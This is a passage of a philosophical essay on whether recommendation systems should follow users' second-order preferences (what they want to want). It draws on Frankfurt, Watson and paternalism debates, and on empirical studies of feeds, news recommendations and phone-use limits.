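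But if Ana's preferences matter only as evidence, the service should go against them whenever it has better evidence. Suppose a thousand viewers much like Ana seriously tried documentaries for a month, and nine hundred stopped wanting to like documentaries. The service would then have some reason to think Ana would too if she tried them. Acting on that evidence might well be good for her, but the service would not be deferring to her preferences.

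Hedonists, who believe that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, can explain Parfit's case in another way: the injections do you no good because you don't enjoy them. But Ana does enjoy quarrel clips, so a hedonist would say that they benefit her tonight, whatever she wishes about her tastes. On a strict application of Lewis's account, they benefit her only if she would want to want them. It seems more plausible to give her enjoyment some weight. Learning to love documentaries might also take many dull evenings, which count against it. So her second-order preferences can be important to her welfare without settling what would be best for her.

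### Smokers who want to stop

Crisp imagines someone proving to you that if he made all your decisions, you would have far more of everything you care about except autonomy. Crisp thinks you would refuse the offer, even though it would benefit you. If refusing is reasonable, then it matters whose judgement guides a change in someone's life, as well as how the change turns out.

Writers on paternalism, which is interference with someone for her own good, make a related distinction between means and ends. Means paternalism helps people reach ends they already have, while ends paternalism replaces those ends with others. John Stuart Mill thought it right to hold back a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is broken, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Kniess observes that much recent writing accepts means paternalism and rejects ends paternalism. His examples include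 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Helping people to acquire the tastes they want looks like means paternalism, or like no paternalism at all if they have asked for help:

1. A shaper should not put its own ends in place of a person's ends, but it may help her reach ends she already has.
2. A person who wants to have a certain taste already has the acquisition of that taste as an end.
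3. So a shaper that helps her acquire it is serving her ends and not replacing them.
4. Since a shaper will affect her tastes in any case, it respects her best by affecting them as she wishes.

In 1991 Robert Goodin used this kind of reasoning to defend anti-smoking measures. As Kniess presents the argument, smokers' behaviour reveals a preference for smoking, but they may also have a higher-order desire to stop. Surveys and other research suggest that most smokers wish they could quit and regret having started. If quitting is what they truly prefer, a government that discourages smoking is helping them satisfy their preferences rather than trying to change them.

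Kniess objects that the same smokers may also prefer that the government neither discourage nor ban smoking. If the government acts on their wish to quit, it could frustrate their wish for it to stay out.

This second wish is a process preference, so a government that defers has to count it. A smoker who wants to quit might welcome a free clinic but resent a ban. The clinic fits everything she wants, while the ban would serve her wish to quit but override her views on how to do it. She can consistently accept some kinds of help and reject others.

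The objection is more serious for a government, because most of its measures affect everybody. Suppose 70 out of 100 smokers want to quit, but 40 of those 70 don't want the government to push them. A tax meant to discourage smoking then fits the second-order preferences of only 30, even though a survey would correctly show that most smokers want to quit. A clinic avoids this problem because it treats only the people who come. Ana's service can also be selective, because it can show different things to different users.

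Kniess also doubts that survey answers always reveal what people want, since respondents may give the answer they think is socially acceptable. A smoker talking to a health researcher knows which answer sounds better, and so does Ana when a form asks whether she would like to watch more documentaries.

One way to test such a wish is to ask the person to give something up for it. A smoker could deposit money that she will get back only if she quits, and Ana could agree to let the service hide quarrel clips after ten at night. Accepting such an arrangement is better evidence of the wish than ticking a box. Refusing is weaker evidence that the wish is absent, because a smoker who badly wants to quit may be short of money or may expect to fail. People also give things up to avoid disapproval, so someone who has learned to be ashamed of a taste could accept the arrangement as readily as someone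 who has thought carefully about that taste.

Kniess also raises a doubt that applies even if every survey answer is sincere. The smoker wants both to stop and to continue, and it is not clear why a government should treat the desire to stop as more authoritative.

### Is a higher-order desire a better one?

In his 1975 essay "Free Agency", Gary Watson argued that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If Ana's wish to like documentaries conflicts with her taste for quarrel clips, counting the wish adds another desire to the conflict but doesn't explain why that desire should prevail. All three arguments for deference depend on such an explanation.

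It is easy to see why Watson was unimpressed by the difference in level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who desires tea. She tends to make herself some, feels an urge for it if she doesn't get it, and keeps thinking about it. Ana's wish could show itself in similar ways. She saves documentaries to a list, feels dissatisfied when she closes the list without choosing one, and thinks about it on the bus. Her wish is about another desire rather than a drink, but that seems to be a difference in subject matter. The wish need not be the stronger desire either. If it were stronger in the sense of moving her to act, she would presumably already be watching documentaries.

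One answer is that second-order preferences usually come from reflection. Ana has thought about how quarrel clips affect her, whereas the clips just appeal to her. This is a good reason to take many second-order preferences seriously, but it means their authority comes from the reflection and not from their being second-order. Someone who has compared hundreds of recordings may have a considered first-order preference for one pianist over another, and a second-order preference can be a passing mood. Watson thought that authority comes from what a person values, not what she merely desires.

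Sometimes the second-order preference also seems to be the mistaken one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a boy from the slave-owning American South who is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is a kind of theft from Jim's owner, and he sets out to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways question him, he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness. He seems to wish that his conscience moved him more and his sympathy less. If someone had granted that wish, Huck would have betrayed his friend.

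A defender could say that deference was meant only for tastes that mainly concern the person who has them. Jim's freedom is not a matter of Huck's taste, and Jim has a claim on anyone who could help him. That seems right, but other counterexamples don't depend on harm to a third person.

Suppose a man's family has taught him to be ashamed of loving other men, and for years he has sincerely wished he could stop loving them. If his video service responded by hiding every film in which two men are happy together, it would be following his second-order preference about his own life, but it would also be reinforcing the shame his family taught him. Many people would say that his love is a better guide than his shame to what would be good for him.

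The snob, a less painful case, wants to like opera because people he admires like it. Deferring to him might turn out well, since some people who start going to the opera for bad reasons end up loving it. But his wish is mostly about his social standing. If he could persuade others that he loved opera while he was secretly bored, he would have most of what he wanted. He could test this by asking whether he would still want the taste if nobody would ever know he had it. Ana could ask herself the same question, since she may want to like documentaries partly because they are more respectable than quarrels.

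By contrast, Frankfurt's unwilling addict and many smokers seem to judge their own cravings soundly. So people's preferences about what to want are only sometimes wiser than the wants themselves, and a system meant to defer to those preferences needs a way to tell when they are.

### Informed and unpressured preferences

The natural proposal is to count only second-order preferences that people form with adequate information and without pressure. Gerald Dworkin and Christman both include a similar condition, called procedural independence, which is meant to exclude reflection that other people have distorted.

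The condition works well for the snob, who would probably stop wishing to like opera if he no longer cared what his acquaintances thought. It also helps with many people who are ashamed of whom they love. Some believe that they are ill, or that no relationship of that kind can last, and some expect to lose their families. Without the false beliefs and the threat, many of them would no longer wish to change.

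But suppose the man has read widely, nobody is threatening him, and he still accepts a religious teaching that condemns his desires. Pointing to his childhood isn't enough to show that he is under pressure, because everyone learned some of their values in childhood. A similar dispute arose in the literature on advertising. Aylsworth reports that Cunningham criticised one demanding account of autonomy because it seemed to imply that adopting almost any ideology, such as Catholicism, undermines a person's autonomy. Aylsworth thinks she overstated the problem, since the question is whether the person came to hold the ideology autonomously. The religious man may have accepted his teaching that way.

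More information would not obviously correct Huck either. He knows Jim as a friend and knows what Jim would be going back to. His mistake is the moral belief that helping Jim is wrong. We could say that nobody is fully informed unless he knows that slavery is wrong, and then Huck's wish would not count. But a system that applied this condition would be relying on its own moral judgement instead of deferring to Huck's. It would be right not to defer, since Huck is wrong about slavery.

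Idealising a person's preferences also raises a problem even when her moral judgement is not in question. Connie Rosati's 1995 article "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" criticised theories on which a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed. To be fully informed about the lives open to her, she would have to know what it would be like to live each one. That knowledge could change her character and what she cares about, and it is then unclear why what she would want after the change should have authority over her as she is now.

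A version of Ana who knew firsthand what it is like to be a documentary maker, a monk and a professional arguer might want the present Ana to give up video altogether and learn the cello. The present Ana could reasonably ask why she should defer to someone who shares her name and childhood but perhaps none of her present interests.

Kniess draws on Rosati's work to make a similar point about smokers. Some writers defend tobacco control by appealing to what smokers would prefer if they were perfectly rational, fully informed and entirely autonomous. If this hypothetical preference is too far from what a smoker actually prefers, she may not recognise it as her own. By contrast, as soon as somebody tells the man at the broken bridge about its condition, he agrees that he did not want to cross. Kniess also notes that people choose careers and partners without full information or perfect rationality,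 and that they would reject any government attempt to correct those choices.

This comparison suggests a more modest idealisation, in which a shaper corrects only mistakes that the person would readily accept as mistakes once told of them. Suppose Ana wants to like documentaries because she believes that quarrel clips are damaging her memory. If there is no evidence that they are, the service can tell her so and ask whether she still wants to change. If she expressed the wish late at night after a friend laughed at her, it can ask again a week later. In both cases the service helps her judge and doesn't have to predict what a better version of her would say.

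The modest version leaves the judgement to Ana, but it still allows some second-order preferences that seem mistaken. The religious man may hear all the evidence, wait a week, and still ask the service to help him stop loving men. The service could tell him that it thinks his shame is mistaken and that it will not work to deepen it. It could refuse in this way without claiming to know what he really wants, and he would be no worse off than if he had never asked. It would be much harder to justify using hidden persuasion to make him proud of his desires after he had told the service to leave them alone.

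## Can a system learn what people want to want, and are they better off when it follows that?

If the welfare argument for deference is right, Ana would be better off with a video service that follows what she wants to want, and people in general should do better with a system that serves these second-order preferences than with one that serves their tastes. The system would also need a way to learn those preferences. Researchers have tested parts of this with news articles, social media posts and phone use, though they rarely asked explicitly about second-order preferences.

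### Articles people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, ran the most direct test. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers used these answers to train models to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings for ten articles from their read-now and save-for-later answers for the other 42.

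In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave read-now and save-for-later answers for the 42 articles, and the system recommended one of the remaining ten. A random draw determined whether each person got the article the models predicted she would actually want most, the one they predicted she would ideally want most, or one picked at random. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, even if they would not have chosen it. Otherwise, the groups might have differed because different people choose to read different things.

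Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. To compare them with each other, Khambatta and colleagues used the 2,504 people for whom the two would have differed. They had registered eleven predictions in advance, and ten held. These are the main results, on seven-point scales except for the first and last rows:

| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
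|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People who got the ideal recommendation enjoyed their article less but felt they had gained more from it, which is roughly what a defender of deference would hope for. But 60% of the people offered their supposedly ideal article chose a random one from a set of ten instead. The extra 35 cents a month that people said they would pay is also weak evidence, because nobody had to pay, and almost half the people in a pilot study had said they would pay nothing. Khambatta and colleagues expect companies to resist switching to ideal recommendations,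 since their profits depend on engagement.

The comparison may also have been fairly easy for the ideal recommendations to win, because readers gave up little of what they wanted. In a simulation using the first group's ratings, the ideal articles scored about 15 points higher than the actual ones on how much people ideally wanted to read them, but only about 4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. Ana would give up more if the service replaced a quarrel clip she loves with a two-hour documentary she would normally abandon after ten minutes. On the other hand, the models were only moderately accurate. Their top pick was among a person's real top three out of ten at least 55% of the time, and Khambatta and colleagues think a technology company with more data could produce larger effects.

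A more basic problem is that participants' "ideal" ratings may not measure ideal preferences as the paper describes them. It describes an ideal preference as one that a person desires to hold, which is a second-order preference. But the study asked participants about reading an article, not about wanting to read it. Suppose Ana gives an article about pensions an ideal rating of 90 out of 100. She may wish she found pensions interesting. She may already find them interesting but be too tired to read about them tonight, or she may think that a responsible adult ought to know about them. Only the first of these is clearly a second-order preference. A researcher could get closer to measuring such preferences by asking whether she wishes she wanted to read the article more than she does, and her answer might be quite different.

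The wish to seem respectable could also distort the results. The ideal recommendations were more likely to include personal finance tips, while the actual ones were more likely to include a paternity scandal. People know that finance tips are supposed to be good for them, so someone who gives respectable answers would say that she would ideally read the tips and, afterwards, that they made her better off. The two answers would then agree even if the tips did her no good. Participants answering anonymously online had little reason to impress anybody, but people can also give answers that let them think well of themselves. It would help to measure something that doesn't depend on a participant's opinion of the article, such as whether she had saved any money six months later.

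### Posts people say they want to see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 which tweets they wanted to see. This is easier to ask than which tweets they wanted to want to see. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, ranked by predicted engagement such as replies, reposts and time spent on a tweet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

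Twitter's selection did only slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets it did worse, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the extra time was poor evidence that they wanted what they saw. The algorithm also favoured tweets whose authors sounded angry, and it left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

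Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from the survey answers by scoring the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, with 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, and people had reported feeling happier after reading them. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The simulated feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side than Twitter's, but about as many on the other side. The researchers caution that twenty tweets is a small pool, and that readers might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with it over time.

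A stated preference of this kind is still a taste in tweets, not a preference about which tastes to have, even though the researchers learned it from what people said instead of what they clicked. Ana could truthfully say that she wants to see more clips like last night's quarrel because she enjoys them, and still wish she didn't enjoy them. When researchers ask people in a survey what they want to see, some probably report what they enjoy and others what they would like to enjoy, and their answers look the same.

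Asking people to judge posts one at a time can also miss what they want from the whole selection. Suppose a survey showed twenty articles to Ricardo, Aylsworth's reader of partisan news who wants a wider range of views. He might reject every article from the other side because each one annoyed him. A feed built from those answers would be narrower than he wants, even though he answered sincerely.

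Another approach is to ask about people's values, which Watson thought had an authority that mere desires lack. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. They compared each person's ranking of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. People's values tended to match those in posts from accounts they followed (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts expressing values they ranked low (−0.15). This mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication Republicans had a very slight match instead.

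Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things that offend them, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Ana replied to quarrel clips to say how awful they were, such a system could show her more of them as a result. This explanation is tentative, since only 149 participants provided usable data on their own likes, reposts and replies. Values are also an imperfect guide to what a feed should contain, since someone who cares deeply about kindness may not want to read posts about it.

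### Time people would rather not spend

People who say they use their phones too much, like people who say they should read about pensions, might not really mean it. As with smokers who say they regret smoking, we can test this by seeing whether they act on it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, did so in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. They studied six apps that participants found especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

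The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so someone who wanted ten more minutes could not get them by raising her limit. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% of the group set limits strict enough to matter and kept using them to the end. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

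Participants were evidently willing to pay for help in using the apps less, but that doesn't show that they wanted different tastes. A man who limits Instagram to get more sleep may be happy to like Instagram. His wish is closer to Frankfurt's second-order volition, since he wants his desire for sleep to determine what he does at midnight.

Allcott and colleagues are better known for a larger estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of use. They calculated this from a model with two parts, temptation and habit, rather than observing it directly. Before a given day, a person values an hour on the apps at what it is worth to her. When the time comes, she acts as though it were worth more, and they call the extra amount temptation. They therefore define a self-control problem as a gap between what she would have chosen in advance and what she chooses at the time. Habit means that using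 the apps now makes her want to use them more later.

To measure habit, the researchers paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use, for three weeks. The group used the apps 56 minutes a day less during the payments, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after they stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. From this decline, the researchers estimated that the share of a habit that survives from one three-week period to the next (ρ) is about 0.299, and that the extra use that each unit of habit causes (λ) is about 1.15.

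The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The model treats this as the direct effect of removing temptation. But someone who uses the apps less also builds up less of a habit, which lowers her use again, and so on. Adding up these effects gives the long-run reduction:

24.3 ÷ (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 1.15 × 0.299/0.701) ≈ 48 minutes a day.

Average use at the start was 153 minutes a day, and 48 minutes is about 31% of that. In the same data, $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes and the limits reduced it by 24.3, so temptation is worth about $2.50 × 24.3/56, or $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would reduce people's use to what they would have chosen in advance.

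About half of the 48 minutes comes from the habit part of the model, which fits the data less well. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, as Allcott and colleagues point out. Their estimate could also be too low, because they assumed that the limits removed all temptation. If the limits removed only some of it, self-control problems would account for more use. Participants had chosen to join the study, which took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched their stated ideals. The researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

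In the policy brief *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) give the figure as about one-third and conclude that policymakers should consider helping people act on their long-run preferences. The 16% reduction is a safer guide to what happened in the experiment.

### Telling a feed what to show

A service could avoid some of this guesswork by letting people describe what they want, and large platforms have started to do so. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes the Your Algorithm feature, which lists the topics Instagram has inferred a user likes and lets her type in what she wants to see more or less of. It began with Reels, Instagram's short videos, and in April 2026 Instagram extended it to the page where people look for new things. Threads, a social network also owned by Meta, has a similar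 feature for temporary preferences. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), people can ask for more posts about a live basketball game, or fewer about a show they haven't caught up on.

Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that recommendations changed surprisingly quickly after its reporter added snowboarding as a topic, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. A company that offers such controls still decides which wishes people can express with them, and Instagram's don't let users ask for fewer advertisements.

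Ana could type "more long documentaries, fewer arguments", and the service would probably comply. But this instruction is about videos, and it would work equally well for someone who already loves documentaries. It leaves out that she tends to abandon them after ten minutes and would like help sticking with them. She also has no obvious way to enter her objection to hidden steering, since that isn't a topic.

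Figures on how many people use such controls are scarce. A journalist at Social Media Today predicted that most people who want more control over their feeds will not use Instagram's feature, but this was an opinion, not a measurement. Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, offers tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of the film-recommendation site MovieLens, found that members did not answer most requests for their opinion. The 78% who used time limits in 2020 had researchers guiding them, which may explain much of the difference.

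When MovieLens members did answer, their guesses about how they would rate a particular film predicted their later ratings better than all of the site's automatic signals combined. Adding the guesses to those signals reduced the error by a quarter. Although the members who felt surest tended to be a little too optimistic, these results suggest that services should ask people about films more often. However, the answers only describe people's tastes. Ana can probably predict quite accurately that she won't enjoy a long documentary tonight, but that doesn't tell the service whether to help her become someone who would.

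People also find it hard to describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like, such as one for funny posts or research news. Half then wrote a second description using written advice. The other half answered a chatbot's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. Each person then saw two feeds of real Bluesky posts side by side, one built from their first description and one from their second.

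Of those who talked to the chatbot, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the feed based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. Written advice alone made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. People approved of 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds based on their first descriptions. These gains are modest, but they suggest that a service could learn more by asking follow-up questions than by giving users an empty text box.

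The interview also seems to have changed its participants. People who had been interviewed rated the feeds from their first descriptions lower than people who had only read the advice rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues think the interview made people more exacting, because they had to work out what they did and didn't want. If a similar interview left Ana with a clearer wish to like documentaries, she might have had that wish all along or formed it in reply to the questions.

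More controls don't necessarily solve these problems. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) let groups of seven and ten people adjust Bluesky feeds using buttons, filters and, in the larger group, written requests. Buttons were quick, but they recorded a reaction without the reason, and seven participants found that the system had guessed the reason wrongly. Someone who presses "less like this" under a clip of an argument may be tired of arguments or may just dislike one of the people in it. Goyal and colleagues also warn that stored instructions go out of date and users then have to clean them up. They report that people who tried *Bonsai* (2025), a tool for building a feed from a written description, liked seeing how it worked but found it more effort than their usual feeds.

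### Did anybody's tastes change?

A system can give people more of what they ideally want without changing what they like. None of these studies followed people for long enough, or asked the right questions, to find out whether they came to like what they wished they liked. Khambatta and colleagues came closest when they asked participants how likely they were to read similar articles in future. They predicted that people whose article fitted their actual preferences would say they were more likely to, and this was the only prediction that failed.

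Among people who would not have chosen their recommended article, those with an ideal recommendation were slightly more willing to read similar articles afterwards, by 0.27 points on the seven-point scale. There was no such difference among people who had chosen theirs. This could suggest that Ana might come to like documentaries if she watched one she would normally skip. But the contrast between the two groups was only borderline statistically significant, and participants were reporting an intention minutes after reading a single article.

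The payments in the phone study had a longer-lasting effect. Six weeks after the money stopped, people who had been paid were still using the apps less than other people, although most of the effect had gone. They may have come to find the apps less appealing, or they may have got out of the routine of opening them. Researchers also need to keep measuring after the help ends, because measurements taken only during the payments would have shown a reduction of 56 minutes a day and missed most of the decline in that effect.

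Ana's wish is the kind that people often fail to act on. "Highbrow Films Gather Dust", a 2009 study of online DVD rentals by Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, is cited by Khambatta and colleagues. It found that customers kept films they thought they should watch, such as documentaries, longer than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action films. They had sincerely chosen the documentaries, but on any given evening they seem to have preferred something else. Counting rentals would have made it look as if these customers were acquiring a taste for documentaries.

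A better test would recruit several hundred people who share Ana's wish and agree to let a service help them. The service would help a randomly chosen half for six months and leave the others' recommendations alone, because some people's tastes change without help. Then it would stop helping and, for another few months, show everyone documentaries and quarrel clips equally prominently. If the people it had helped chose documentaries more often than the others did, watched them to the end and enjoyed them, their tastes would probably have changed as they wished. If they chose documentaries but were bored by them, they would have acquired a habit without the liking that Ana wanted.

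## If second-order preferences judge tastes, what judges second-order preferences?

Ana wants to like documentaries, but she also wishes she were less anxious about self-improvement. She feels behind other people her age, reads articles about how successful people spend their evenings, and then adds another documentary to her list. If the service should defer to her wish to like documentaries rather than her taste for quarrel clips, perhaps it should also consider whether she is glad to have that wish. She may have a preference about that too, which would raise the same question again.

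This is the regress of levels, and it threatens the whole case for deference:

1. A taste has authority over what a shaper does only if the person endorses the taste.
2. To endorse a taste is to have a second-order preference for having it.
3. No preference of any order has authority unless the person endorses it, and a preference without authority can't give authority to another.
4. So a second-order preference needs a third-order preference behind it, which needs a fourth-order preference, and so on.
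5. Either this series never ends, or it stops at a preference that the person has not endorsed.
6. Nobody has an endless series of preferences, and an unendorsed preference gives no authority to anything below it.
7. So nobody's tastes have any authority.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. Harry Frankfurt and Michael Bratman deny that every endorsement needs another endorsement behind it. Gary Watson denies that endorsing something is just having a preference. Coherence theorists deny that support must come from a higher order. One could also accept an endless series of endorsements, but Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, rejects this because people who kept appealing to higher orders would lose track of what they really want.

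Before applying any of these replies to Ana, the service must know what she means. She might wish she could stop wanting to like documentaries and enjoy her clips in peace. She might be glad that she wants to like them, but wish that curiosity were her reason. Or her two wishes might be largely unrelated, as when someone wants both to learn Spanish and to worry less. Only the first of these counts directly against helping her.

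### Deciding to stop

Frankfurt saw the problem in his 1971 essay. He thought that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders, unless a decisive commitment to one desire gives them a better reason to stop. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If somebody asks whether he wants to want to be moved by it, he can answer that the question does not arise. Frankfurt said that his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders.

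Watson called this arbitrary, because it seems only to forbid further questions. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, adds that being too tired or unwilling to go on does not settle whether one was right to stop, just as refusing to consider an opponent's point of view does not win the argument.

Peeters describes how Frankfurt answered this question in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the total forever, but he can stop without being arbitrary if his results agree and he has no reason to expect a different total.

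The comparison with checking a sum explains why it can be sensible to stop asking, but not why the answer has authority. Checking a sum is useful because there is a correct total, which a careful person will probably find. If Ana asked herself ten times whether she wants to like documentaries and answered yes every time, that would show that her wish is stable, but wishes that come from anxiety are often stable too. Her answers would be evidence of more than stability only if they tracked some further fact, such as what is good for her, and then that fact would have the authority.

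The other replies face a similar dilemma. The place where the series stops looks arbitrary unless something supports it, and then the final preference's authority may come entirely from that support rather than from its place in the series. Irving Thalberg's "Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action" (1978) and Marilyn Friedman's *Autonomy and the split-level self* (1986) are two other well-known challenges to the idea that the higher level has a special claim to be the person's own.

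On Frankfurt's early view, the service should ask Ana whether she has made up her mind, and help her if she has. But a button marked "I'm committed" would be a poor way to find out, because people anxious about self-improvement often press such buttons without having made up their minds.

### Having no objection

Frankfurt tried again in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), using a notion he called satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire if nothing in her tends towards changing her condition. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), the resulting view is that a desire is someone's own if she has a higher-order desire that it lead her to act and no still higher aversion to that higher-order desire. This stops the regress because having no objection is not a further attitude that she would need to endorse.

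It also makes endorsement very easy. In his Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt described identifying with one's desires as the default and allowed that people may accept them in "weary resignation". Peeters, drawing on David Velleman, objects that someone may offer no resistance because she is depressed, bored or lazy. Suppose Ana gave up on documentaries after a bad winter and no longer minded. She would then be satisfied with her taste for quarrels, and the service would have no reason to offer her anything else.

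Frankfurt's answer was that the lack of resistance has to be reflective. Peeters doubts that an absence can be reflective, but it seems possible. A tenant who reads her lease and finds nothing to object to differs from one who never reads it, although neither objects. The trouble is that reading the lease is then what gives her agreement more weight. If she found several things to object to but signed because she had nowhere else to live, we can infer little from her silence about what she wanted.

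*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* responds to critics who say Frankfurt's theory lacks normative foundations by pointing out that he was mainly trying to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. The 2005 lectures contain a useful test of whether someone cares about something. She may want to flick away a crumb and not mind if the desire disappears. But when she cares about something, Frankfurt says, she wants to keep wanting it and will try to refresh the desire if it fades. So the service could ask Ana how she would feel if she woke up tomorrow with no wish to like documentaries. If she would be relieved, the wish is not something she cares about in Frankfurt's sense, and the service should leave it alone. If she would feel that she had lost something, the service has a reason to help.

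She might feel both. Frankfurt's ideal is wholeheartedness, which means having no such conflict, so his account gives the service no clear guidance when Ana is torn. The service should not try to cure her of being torn, either. Peeters retells Velleman's argument about the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father but repressed the hatred. Velleman thinks the repression made him ill, not the mixed feelings. Frankfurt replied that repressing a desire means hiding it from oneself, which his account does not require. But *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, argues more generally that mixed desires sometimes contribute to a person's well-being. Ana's doubts about self-improvement, for example, may stop her from filling every evening with it.

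In the same lectures Frankfurt described another regress. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so to know whether it is important we must already know whether the difference is. He thought this series could end only with what a person actually cares about, which is a matter of fact that she often can't change by deciding to. Frankfurt does not claim that anything justifies this last step, and Piper finds it unacceptable to stop there. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of the same book, she imagines that her most urgent desire is to spend her evenings howling at the moon. Having the desire doesn't justify it, she argues, so the standard that ends the series must not depend on the desires people happen to have.

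### What Ana thinks is worth doing

Watson looked for such a standard in people's judgements about what is good. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no value in doing so, not even value that other considerations outweigh. Wanting something is therefore different from valuing it. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that, in a cool and honest moment, she would say make for a good and defensible life.

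On this view, endorsement begins with a judgement about what is worth doing, and second-order preferences follow from that judgement. People usually ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. If Ana concludes that learning about glaciers is worth an evening, she will therefore want to act on her desire to learn about them.

Watson also explains why the questions stop. Ana can reject any one of her values, but only by relying on others. If she tried to reject them all at once, she would have no point of view left to judge them from.

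This helps with her anxiety, because Watson does not count every attitude that sounds like a value as one. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty about leaving his wife even though he now sees no justification for staying. His guilt comes from his upbringing, not from his judgement about what to do. Ana's feeling that she ought to be improving herself could be like this. The service could ask what she thinks is good about documentaries. If she says that she wants to understand the world better and thinks this is worth some effort, it should help her. If she can say only that she feels guilty when she watches anything else, the service has learned that she is anxious, but not yet that she values watching documentaries.

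She may well say both. In that case, the service should offer documentaries without using her anxiety to get her to watch them. It could leave out progress bars, daily streaks and messages about what other viewers have finished. If she also thinks that quarrel clips are harmless fun, the service should count giving them up as a loss. Watson makes a similar distinction between a man who gives up sex because he thinks it is the devil's work, and so believes he has lost nothing, and a celibate who thinks he is giving up something good for something better.

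But it isn't obvious why Ana's judgement should decide the matter. It may have authority because it is likely to be true, but then it is only evidence, and following it is not deference. If it has authority because it is hers, we need to explain why it is more hers than her desires are. Watson later conceded, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), that people can be fully behind doing something they don't think best, because it is fun or thrilling. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories of autonomy have failed to distinguish two forms of endorsement, both of which matter. On a Friday night, Ana might judge that a documentary would be more worthwhile yet be perfectly content to watch people shout about a parking space. A service that always followed her judgement about what is most worthwhile could give her the very earnest life she is worried about.

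Watson's best defence is that judgements can be supported or challenged with reasons. Frankfurt allowed second-order volitions to be capricious, so Ana could have one without being able to say anything in its favour. But if she judges that something is worth doing, she can explain why, and somebody can show her that she is mistaken. This doesn't guarantee that her values are good, but it gives her a way to correct them without another order of desire.

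### Plans that last longer than an evening

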